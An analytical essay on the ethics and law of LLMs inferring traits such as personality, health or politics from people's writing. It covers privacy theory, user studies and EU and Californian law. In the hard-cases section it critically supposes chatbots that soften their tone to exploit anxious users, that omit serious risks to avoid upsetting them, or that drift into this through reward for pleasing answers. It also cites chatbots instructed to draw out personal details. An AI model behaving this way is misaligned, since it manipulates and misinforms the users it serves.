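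Rumbold and Wilson reject this conclusion because they think people can waive a right only intentionally. Someone who leaves the keys in their car has not given the car away. Likewise, people can't intend to reveal something if they don't know that readers could infer it. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of an actress called Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that a specialist could deduce from it a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher deduces it and tells the newspapers. In their view, he violates her privacy even though she published the data herself.

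Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, the Inference Principle, that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work properly. Smith may not have known that this follows, and may not want Tom to know it, but Tom seems to have done nothing wrong. He combined what Smith told him with what he had read in a textbook. Mainz argues that if each step was legitimate, it is difficult to see how Tom could have violated Smith's right to privacy.

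Mainz also objects that Rumbold and Wilson's view would mean that some thoughts violate other people's rights. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's privacy just by deducing her illness from the stories she tells at a party. Mainz finds that very hard to believe. He imagines a data scientist who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican, and whose neighbour owns one and loves to talk about it but keeps his politics private. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, the data scientist might have to avoid hearing about the truck so that he doesn't infer his neighbour's politics.

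Mainz's argument about thoughts is the stronger one, since people can't hold a conversation without drawing conclusions. But his principle protects profilers less than it seems to, because it applies only to legitimately obtained information, and he concedes that companies may have gathered much of theirs illegitimately. He also suggests that Tom would be deceiving Smith by asking about the dialysis if Tom knew what the answer would reveal and knew that Smith didn't. That description fits the chatbots that Zhan and colleagues instructed to draw out personal details.

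The dialysis example is also unusually favourable to Mainz, because its conclusion is practically certain. He relies partly on the idea that whoever gives away some information gives away whatever it entails. But writing "sick of" a lot makes it only somewhat more likely that someone is neurotic. Mainz says the kind of inference makes no difference, which may be right for his argument about legitimate steps. It is much less plausible that a writer has already given away a conclusion that the text doesn't entail.

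Mainz defends only inferring people's traits. He allows that Facebook may act wrongly if it uses people's inferred political views to target them. The first premise can therefore stand as a description of what happens, and the moral judgment depends on how someone uses the inference.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a widely used theory from the information technology ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, explains how a new use of public text can be objectionable. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it fits the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship. A friend who passes on details of someone's troubled marriage breaks such a norm, but a tenant who gives a landlord financial details does not.

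Comparing an information flow with the norms requires specifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the conditions under which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. The table applies this scheme to the comment about a hook turn, supposing that a company profiles the writer for a political campaign.

| Parameter | Comment on the forum | Profile sold to a campaign |
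|---|---|---|
| Subject | The commuter | The commuter |
| Sender | The commuter | A profiling company |
| Recipient | People who read the forum | A political campaign |
| Type of information | A complaint about traffic | Home city and level of anxiety |
| Transmission principle | Anyone may read it and reply | Sold without the commuter's knowledge |

Only the subject is the same in both columns, so anyone who replies that "the text was public" overlooks four changes. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places, where people can see other passers-by but can't see who is watching them on camera.

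*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, acknowledges that contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. The theory is hard to apply here mainly because it relies on norms, and there are few settled norms for what a program may conclude from a forum post. Norms also change. If profiling becomes routine, people may come to expect it, and it would then be acceptable under a theory based only on expectations. Nissenbaum avoids this by requiring norms to be legitimate, and she ties each setting to its purposes and values, such as curing disease in healthcare. But she grants that people disagree about those purposes. The theory is therefore better for identifying what has changed than for judging whether the change is wrong.

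Treating all public writing as off limits would be a mistake. Zimmer (2018) points out that a rule against ever quoting tweets in research could be paternalistic, because it would ignore the care some people put into writing for the public. Someone who publishes political essays under their own name presumably wants readers to draw conclusions about their politics.

### Foresight and the terms of service

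One objection to the second premise is that users accept terms of service and should know by now what companies do with their words. Mainz notes that many people do know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. A person can arguably lose a right through carelessness, without meaning to give it up. But this seems fair only if a reasonably careful person would have expected the inference.

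Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can tell which traits an LLM could infer from a piece of writing. They gave 240 American adults four short comments each from SynthPAI, a collection of artificial Reddit-style posts. Each comment revealed one of eight traits, such as age or occupation, and participants rated how likely an LLM would be able to infer each of the eight. Two of the five possible answers counted as spotting a trait, so someone answering at random would spot the revealed trait 40% of the time. Participants spotted it 48% of the time. 8% spotted all four traits, and 14% spotted none. People who used chatbots often did no better than those who rarely did.

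The average combines very different results for different traits. Participants noticed 67% of the time when a comment gave away the writer's location, but only 21% of the time when it gave away an occupation, which is well below chance.

A second score also gave participants credit for ruling out traits that the comment did not reveal. They averaged 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers, but answering "very unlikely" for every trait without reading the comments would have scored 0.50.

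The researchers then told the participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that an LLM could no longer infer the trait. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same information. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, is designed for explicit ones such as names. Depending on the setting, it succeeded with 24% or 12% of the comments in which it found anything to change.

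Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in. In one comment, a taxi driver who had turned 30 wrote that people now respected "me driving them around more." A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model still guessed the job. In another comment, replacing "MBA" with "my degree" worked because it removed the clue.

The rewriting result is the stronger evidence for the second premise. The participants knew what they had to hide and still failed nearly three-quarters of the time. They were rewriting other people's comments, though, and might have recognized the clues more easily in their own. But they also knew the study was about inference, a prompt that someone chatting at home doesn't have. The survey didn't cover personality, but very few people could say what their use of "the" and "I" reveals about them. The premise seems well supported for personality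 and occupation, but rather weak for location.

Accepting the terms of service does little to help people foresee how their writing will be used. Nissenbaum describes "notice and choice" as a purely procedural standard, under which a company respects privacy as long as it notifies people and lets them refuse, whatever it then does. In a 2011 article quoted in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, she cited evidence that people don't read privacy policies, don't understand them when they do, and realistically couldn't read them all. Even a careful reader wouldn't learn from a clause about "personalising your experience" that it covers an estimate of how anxious they are. The terms are also an agreement with the platform, so somebody who scrapes a forum and profiles its members has no agreement with those members, whether or not the platform's terms legally bind the scraper.

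People seem to give their agreement with the platform some weight. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had 18 regular ChatGPT users load their own chat histories into a tool that showed them what an LLM could infer. The users rated 215 inferences. They mostly reacted with interest, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

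Their comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference and for what.

| Use of the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves its conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers target advertisements | 2.58 |
| Outside tools personalize actions for the user | 2.34 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to use the platform and got something in return, but had made no such agreement with advertisers. One said they had "consented and signed away that violation" in exchange for help with emails. Each question paired one recipient with one use, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the recipient from that of the purpose. They therefore don show how people feel about a platform using its own inferences to choose advertisements, as a company like OpenAI or Meta would.

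Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. They gave an average comfort rating of 1.74 to the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 to the 12 they found intrusive but not surprising. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" about an inference that she might be socially isolated. The study had only 18 participants, mostly young and used to AI, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the results are some evidence that the people concerned, and not only philosophers, care whether they could have foreseen an inference.

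### The salesperson and the relevant advertisement

A good car salesperson who notices that a customer is nervous talks about the brakes instead of the acceleration. An advertiser who infers neuroticism from someone's posts and then advertises the brakes seems to be doing the same thing on a larger scale. If so, the third premise describes ordinary persuasion. Defenders of advertising also argue that it helps markets work by telling people about products. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) acknowledge this argument in *Online Manipulation* before giving a more critical account.

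Susser and colleagues distinguish three kinds of influence. Persuading someone means openly offering reasons or incentives and leaving the choice to them. Coercing someone means removing every acceptable alternative, though the victim at least knows what is happening. Manipulating someone means influencing their decisions covertly.

They illustrate the difference with someone who loves martinis but should not drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them but not manipulating them, because the drinker can see what the friends are doing and resist. If the friends instead quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will come across them, they are manipulating the drinker, even if the drinker would agree that drinking less is a good idea. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three scholars, defines online manipulation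 more narrowly, as using information technology to covertly influence someone "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities".

On this account, the salesperson differs from the advertiser because the customer can see the salesperson, knows the salesperson wants a sale, and can guess why the conversation turned to brakes. Someone who sees the advertisement also knows that a company wants a sale, but doesn't know that the company chose the wording after a program had read two years of their posts.

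The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has questioned whether anyone can say what "hidden" means. Governments put graphic warnings on cigarette packets, for instance, without explaining the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people don't need to know every mechanism, and that an influence is hidden if it defeats assumptions people can usually rely on. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung rightly assumes that health officials want people to stop smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be wrong, and smokers could fairly say the industry had manipulated them.

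Defining manipulation as hidden influence is reasonable, but it means that as more people assume every advertisement reflects a secret profile, less of the profiling counts as manipulation, even if the companies change nothing. Awareness does not always help, either. In one of the persuasion experiments, advertisements matched to a personality trait kept their advantage after the researchers warned people about the matching, although Susser and colleagues hold that people can weigh an influence like any other consideration once they know about it.

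Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. Roughly, the manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the other person gets good reasons. This test applies to salespeople as well as advertisers. Describing a car's brakes to a nervous driver gives them a good reason to buy it, since brakes matter to safety. Frightening the same driver into buying an expensive warranty they don't need is manipulative, even face to face. The comparison with salespeople therefore shows that not all tailoring is manipulation, but it doesn't excuse tailoring that exploits a weakness, because a decent salesperson wouldn't do that either.

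Another defence of targeting is that people benefit from relevant advertisements. Many do, and the third premise is false for anyone who would welcome an advertisement even after learning how the company chose it. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, people were much more comfortable with inferences they found useful (a correlation of 0.61). One participant was willing to overlook "being a little creeped out" for answers that saved time.

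Advertisers rarely need a hidden estimate of someone's personality to make an advertisement relevant. If a driver asks about dashboard cameras, the question alone is enough reason to show an advertisement for one. Inferring how anxious the driver is mainly helps the advertiser decide how to influence them. A company that is confident people would welcome such profiling could ask them, though most people gave nothing when Zhan and colleagues openly asked for personal information in return for a more personalized chat.

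### When the attempt fails or the profile is wrong

Inferred personality scores are often wrong, and most advertisements fail. If the lender mistakes a careful saver for an impulsive spender, and the saver ignores the advertisement, any harm is hard to identify. According to the fourth premise, the lender has still wronged the saver.

Susser and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They treat manipulation as something that has to succeed, just as a lie deceives only if someone believes it. They therefore focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They say the practice described in Facebook's document on teenagers' emotions would undoubtedly be manipulative if the company had engaged in it, which it denies. They also judge Cambridge Analytica's practices manipulative, without knowing whether these changed any votes.

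This does not explain why an unsuccessful attempt is wrong. Susser and colleagues' main answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy, people's ability to make decisions for reasons they recognize as their own. They borrow an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would choose better. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a critical essay, replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that researchers would have to show by experiment that online manipulation reduces autonomy.

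Experiments on persuasion found mostly small effects, which makes this reply harder to dismiss. Even if manipulation reduces autonomy when it works, an advertisement that the saver ignored has not reduced the saver's autonomy. The fourth premise therefore needs another basis. Susser and colleagues mention one in a footnote, Immanuel Kant's principle that people should not treat others merely as means. On this principle, an attempt to manipulate someone can be wrong even if it fails, much like a lie that nobody believes. A lender who searches for people with poor self-control in order to sell them debt treats them merely as means, whether or not they click.

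That seems enough to make the attempt wrong, but not always seriously so. Secretly matching a crossword advertisement to someone's level of openness is a very minor wrong, if it is one at all. The wrong is greater when more is at stake or the profiler exploits a weakness, and Susser and colleagues think political decisions need more protection than purchases.

Inaccuracy weakens the complaint about privacy more than the complaint about manipulation. Mainz finds it strange to suppose that a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy, and a wrong guess does expose nothing about them. But people still mind wrong guesses. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they considered inaccurate and 15 of the 166 they considered accurate, so they were about seven times as likely to be uncomfortable with an inaccurate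 one. Some may have called true inferences inaccurate because they were unwelcome, but others had a clear grievance. For example, one participant had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about them.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the argument to one real service, one real safeguard and two hypothetical uses.

| Case | 1. Not given | 2. Not foreseeable | 3. Unexpected or unacceptable influence | Wronged even if it fails? |
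|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | Often | Yes | Doubtful | Not on this argument |
| Age prediction to protect children | Usually | Mostly not | Mostly not | No |
| Gambling advertisement for an impulsive person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that softens its tone | Yes | Partly | Depends on the aim | Only if the aim is to exploit |

In 2014 the charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone its users followed on Twitter and alerted those users if someone seemed to be going through a tough time. As Rumbold and Wilson recount, it did this without informing the people whose tweets it scanned or asking for their consent. Samaritans argued that the tweets were public and so "user privacy is not an issue". Within a couple of days, members of the public started a petition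 against the app. The charity suspended the app and then withdrew it permanently, nine days after the launch.

The argument also applies to passing states, such as distress on a particular evening. The first premise holds if the app inferred distress from a pattern of tweets, but not if someone had tweeted outright that they were desperate. The second holds because people expected their followers to read their tweets, but didn't expect a program to monitor them for warning signs. The third is doubtful because Samaritans wanted friends to get in touch, which many people in distress would welcome, and it wasn't exploiting anyone for its own ends.

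Contextual integrity explains the anger better than manipulation does. The app turned a remark to followers into an alert about someone's mental health and sent it to whoever had signed up, who might be a close friend or a bully. Rumbold and Wilson think the charity mistakenly took public tweeting as a sign that people had waived the usual norms. The charity could have let people sign themselves up and name the friends to alert. But those most at risk might never have done so, which is a real argument in the charity's favor.

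**Age prediction.** A system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 satisfies the first premise unless the user has given their real age. The second premise is weak here, because OpenAI describes the system publicly and tells people when it moves them to the version for teenagers. The third mostly fails too, because the system openly restricts what teenagers can see in order to protect a vulnerable group. Some teenagers wouldn't accept this, but asking for their consent would defeat the purpose, and adults routinely restrict what children can see without it. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can fairly complain about the inconvenience, but not about manipulation. If a company used the same estimate to find lonely 15-year-olds and sell them something, the third premise would hold.

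**The gambling advertisement.** Suppose an online casino pays to reach people whose writing suggests that they are impulsive. All the premises hold, because the writers never disclosed the trait, they had no reason to expect anyone to infer it, and the casino is secretly using it to make its offer harder to resist. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants feared that advertisers would use people's health problems or worries about status against them in this way. At the accuracy typical of such programs, most of the people the casino reached would not be especially impulsive. The casino would have tried to exploit them too, but the minority it had judged correctly would be in the most danger.

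Showing a casino advertisement to someone who asks a chatbot for betting odds doesn't require inferring a personal trait, so any complaint would have to be about gambling advertisements in general. A casino that does target impulsive people might label its advertisement, "You are seeing this because your messages suggest that you act on impulse." The influence would no longer be hidden, so it would not be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. It would still be manipulation under Klenk's if the casino didn't care whether gambling was a good idea for the reader. Klenk's definition seems better here, because an impulsive person may read the label and place the bet anyway.

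A chatbot might infer from a user's messages that they are anxious and answer more gently. The first premise holds here, but the second holds only partly, because people expect a conversation partner to adjust to their mood, though perhaps not to keep an estimate of their personality. Opinions differ on whether this is more acceptable than advertising. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study found visible recommendations less intrusive than a chatbot "changing how it talks to you".

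Whether the third premise holds depends on why the chatbot is being gentle. Most people would accept a gentle tone that helps the user take in an answer about a medical test, and the chatbot could openly say that it was keeping things short because the user seemed worried. The premise holds if the company softens the tone to keep anxious people talking for longer or to sell them a subscription. It also holds if the chatbot leaves out a serious risk to avoid upsetting the user, who then makes a decision without knowing about it.

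A chatbot may also learn to do this without anyone planning it, if its training rewards answers that users like. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden, so by their definition this would not be manipulation at first. The company would find that defence harder to use once it had noticed the pattern and decided to keep it.

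## What the law says about inferred traits

In the European Union, a social network that infers a member's religion from their posts may not use that inference to choose advertisements, even if the member agrees. It may use an inference that the member is impulsive if the member consents. In California, the network may generally use both inferences without asking first.

### Personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), has applied since 2018. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Information can meet this definition even if it is false or didn't come from the person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. A program's guess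 that a writer is neurotic is also an assessment of a person.

The GDPR usually still covers pseudonymous writing, because a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them indirectly, for example through an online account. The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier explains in Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025) that data are not personal if the risk of identification is insignificant, for instance because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour. Lermen and colleagues showed that LLMs make re-identification cheaper, so more pseudonymous writing may count as personal data without any change in the law.

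The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. But it exempts "purely personal or household" activities, so someone who pastes an ex-partner's posts into a chatbot out of jealousy may be exempt, although stalking laws could still apply.

### Special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, or that concern their health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the exceptions, which include explicit consent and data the person has manifestly made public, but not a company's commercial interest.

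In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT*, the CJEU ruled that sensitive information can be special category data even if someone has to deduce it. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, and an ethics commission published most of this online. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

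The CJEU rejected a narrower reading of Article 9 based on its wording. The article covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" could mean that the data must be about orientation directly. The court reasoned that this distinction would weaken the protection that Article 9 was meant to give.

A year later, in *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU considered Meta's practice of collecting data on Facebook users' visits to other websites and linking it to their accounts. It held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to find it out. If a company's software wrongly labels a Christian as Muslim, the company has still processed special category data.

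Neither judgment involved a statistical guess from someone's writing. A partner's name reveals sexual orientation with far more certainty than a few hundred forum comments usually do. The court came closer to the problem in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), where it treated customers' online orders for medicines from a pharmacy as health data, even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves. How likely an inference must be to count is still unsettled.

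The exception for data that someone has manifestly made public may not cover every trait inferred from public posts. According to the CJEU, the person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to everyone. A blogger who writes about going to Mass every Sunday has arguably done this with their religion, but one whose use of "I" hints at depression hardly intended to disclose it.

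This reading resembles Rumbold and Wilson's view that people can give up privacy only intentionally. The CJEU has not ruled on a trait inferred from public writing, so a profiler could make Mainz's argument that anyone may draw conclusions from what they legitimately read. But in a related case in October 2024, the court held that Meta was not entitled to use other data about the campaigner Max Schrems's sexual orientation for advertising just because he had mentioned it at a public event.

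Most of the traits that researchers infer from text are not special categories.

| Inferred trait | EU special category data | California "sensitive" information |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Depression | Yes | Yes |
| Political opinions | Yes | Not listed |
| Age, gender, income | No | No |
| Big Five personality | Not in itself | No |

Neuroticism is a borderline case. People who score high are more prone to depression, so a high enough score might count as health information. But if any statistical link were enough, nearly all writing would be special category data, since even supporting a particular football club can hint at religion in some cities.

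### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. People have fairly strong rights over the data a company collects about them, but much weaker rights over what it infers from that data. Under the GDPR, someone can easily correct a wrong postcode, but it is harder to correct a prediction that they will probably miss a loan payment, because they can't prove it false.

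Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

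A lender that judged applicants' self-control from their Facebook posts would struggle to meet the proposal's requirements. It would have to justify using exclamation marks as evidence about credit and admit that its program was wrong about four applicants in ten. The proposal would do less about advertising, because showing someone an advertisement may not count as an important decision. A very accurate program could also pass the reliability test while exposing more about people, so the proposal's protection would depend heavily on who decides which inferences are acceptable.

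EU law has no general right of this kind. The closest right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check, and the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission nearly proposed removing inferences from Article 9. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, leaked in November 2025. It limited most special category data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, while a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not. Ruschemeier pointed out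 that large platforms can infer sensitive traits without asking for them, so the change would have helped those platforms most.

The Commission dropped that amendment from the proposal it published on 19 November 2025. Anu Talus, who chaired the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved", according to *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025).

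The published proposal still included a narrower definition of personal data. Information would no longer be personal for a company that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the individual, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. A firm that bought chat logs without names could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to its profiles. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports that European data protection authorities opposed the narrower definition in February 2026.

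The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its own position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It decided to keep the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", subject to a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

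As of December 2026, none of this is law, and the GDPR's existing definitions and the CJEU's broad reading of Article 9 still apply. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. In its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online tracking, so the outcome is hard to predict.

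### Inferences in Californian law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence, abilities or aptitudes. That list covers personality more clearly than anything in the GDPR does. The act applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and to some smaller ones that deal in large amounts of personal data.

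In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that consumers can see the inferences a business has generated about them internally, provided the business drew them from the kinds of information listed in the California Consumer Privacy Act and used them to build a profile. This applies whether the underlying facts came from the consumer, a data broker or public records. The business may withhold its algorithm as a trade secret, but it has to disclose the inferences. An attorney general's opinion doesn't bind the courts, though they usually give it weight.

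Consumers have a stronger right to see an inference than to delete it. They can ask a business to delete information it "collected from" them, but a business could argue that it produced the personality score itself. They can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them.

### Consent and the right to object

A company that uses an inferred trait for advertising in the EU needs a legal basis under the GDPR, even if the trait isn't sensitive. Advertisers have often relied on their legitimate interests, which the GDPR's preamble accepts as a possible basis for direct marketing. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU rejected this basis for Facebook's personalised advertising, reasoning that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect the operator to use their data that way without their consent. The court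 also doubted that personalised content was necessary to fulfil the contract with the user, since Facebook could offer its service without it.

How far this extends is open to argument. The formal ruling, which the EU's rights agency (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, only sets conditions under which a platform may rely on legitimate interests. Barczentewicz concludes in *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case Part 2* that the court did not definitively settle the question for Meta. A shop that sorts its own customers into a few broad groups has a better case than a platform that follows people across the web. A company that infers personality from private messages seems closer to Facebook, because few people would expect it to do so.

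Valid consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so agreeing to a vague clause about personalisation would probably not be enough. A dominant platform can still obtain valid consent, but it has to prove that users were free to refuse.

Article 21 of the GDPR, *Right to object*, also lets people object to direct marketing, including any profiling for it, without giving a reason. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to object to processing of personal data* that the company must stop as soon as it receives the objection. This right helps only people who know about the profiling. The GDPR requires companies that obtain people's data from other sources to tell those people, normally within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Somebody who scrapes a forum with 100,000 pseudonymous members will probably claim that exemption.

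### Sensitive traits, minors and politics

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans some advertising on online platforms even if the user consents. Article 26 bans advertisements based on profiling with special category data. Article 28 bans advertisements based on profiling with a user's personal data when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Platforms don't have to collect more data to find out a user's age.

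The first of these bans stops a social network from using an inferred illness, but not an inferred personality score. Both bans apply only to "online platforms", services that store what users provide and share it with the public, and they exempt most small companies. A chatbot that answers one person in private probably isn't an online platform. But Meta uses AI conversations to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which clearly are online platforms.

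The EU's rules on political advertising are stricter. Since 10 October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has allowed online political advertisers to use personal data to target people only if the organisation responsible collected the data from them, they gave explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising, and the targeting does not involve profiling with special category data.

A personality score inferred from scraped posts fails the first condition. A campaign that collected emails directly from its supporters might claim to meet it, but they would have provided only the emails, not the score. The campaign would still need their specific consent to use either.

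The largest platforms responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both cited the difficulty of complying. This ended microtargeted political advertisements on their services, but also untargeted ones, so a small party has lost a cheap way to announce a public meeting. Unpaid political posts continue, and recommendation software still determines who sees them.

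### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. A regulator would have to establish every element of the ban. The table applies these elements to the example from the discussion of consent, a casino that secretly targets people whose writing suggests they are impulsive.

| Element | The casino's advertisement |
|---|---|
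| Someone markets or uses an AI system | Yes, to infer the trait and choose the advertisement |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, because the targeting is hidden but the advertisement is visible |
| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Hard to prove for one advertisement |
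| It leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Possible for a few people, but hard to show for any one of them |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Plausible for heavy gambling losses |

The persuasion experiments would help the casino's defence. If matching an advertisement to an inferred trait changes the decision of one reader in 250, a regulator can hardly show that it impaired any particular reader's judgment. The act's preamble also states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

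Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It still requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a hidden technique or impaired judgment. The vulnerability must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so impulsiveness doesn't count. A casino that targeted people deep in debt would be easier to prosecute than one that targeted people who tend to bet without thinking, although the second group might lose just as much.

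Both bans apply whether the distortion is the aim or only an effect, so a company can break them without meaning to harm anyone. This makes the act broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires an intention to hide the influence. But the act also requires significant harm, which makes it much narrower than any of the philosophical definitions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

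The act also bans social scoring, explicitly including scores based on inferred personality. The ban applies when someone classifies people over time by their behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics, and the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. A letting agency might well break the ban if it rejected tenants because of a conscientiousness score from their old forum posts. Using the score to choose which advertisement a tenant sees is much less likely to break it.

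### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data to deduce traits such as ethnicity, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Both bans apply only to systems that use biometric data, which comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so they do not seem to cover inferring traits from text.

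Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system that infers an employee's emotions from how they type uses biometric data, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, but a system that infers them from the words typed does not. An employer therefore may not use software to detect anger in an employee's voice, but this ban doesn't stop the employer from using an LLM to look for anger in the employee's emails. The GDPR and employment law still apply to the emails.

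Writing style might be a way around the distinction. How often someone writes "the" is fairly stable, so one could argue that style is a behavioural characteristic, like a way of walking. The argument seems weak for an ordinary LLM, which processes style and content together, and no court has ruled on it.

### A chatbot that infers depression

Suppose a chatbot company uses a program to scan its users' conversations for signs of depression and choose their advertisements accordingly. Suppose also that 100 of its 1,000 users are depressed, and that the program correctly flags 70 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. The 160 flagged users start to see advertisements for an expensive wellness subscription.

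| Question | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does privacy law cover the label? | Yes, as health data | Yes, as an inference and as sensitive information |
| Must the company ask first? | Yes, for explicit consent | No, but it must give notice |
| Can the user see the label? | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |
| Can the user stop the advertising use? | Yes, by withdrawing consent or objecting | Yes, by limiting the use of sensitive information |

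In the EU, the 90 users whom the program misjudged have the same right to complain about the processing of health data as the 70 it judged correctly, because the CJEU held in *Meta Platforms* that it doesn't matter whether the inferred information is correct. The company can't rely on its contract with users or its legitimate interests, since neither is an exception under Article 9. The exception for data that users have manifestly made public doesn't apply either, because the conversations were private. That leaves explicit consent, which most people would presumably refuse if the company asked something close to "May we look for signs of depression in your chats and use them to choose advertisements?"

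If the company showed the same advertisements on a social network, the Digital Services Act would ban them even for users who had agreed. The AI Act probably wouldn't apply to the wellness subscription, because wasting money on it is unlikely to count as significant harm. It might apply if the company advertised high-interest loans instead, because long-term depression can be a disability and the Act bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to disability.

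EU consumer law may fit better than the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) treats knowingly exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment as a sign of an aggressive practice. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm, but a regulator would have to show that an advertisement was likely to change what the average member of the targeted group bought.

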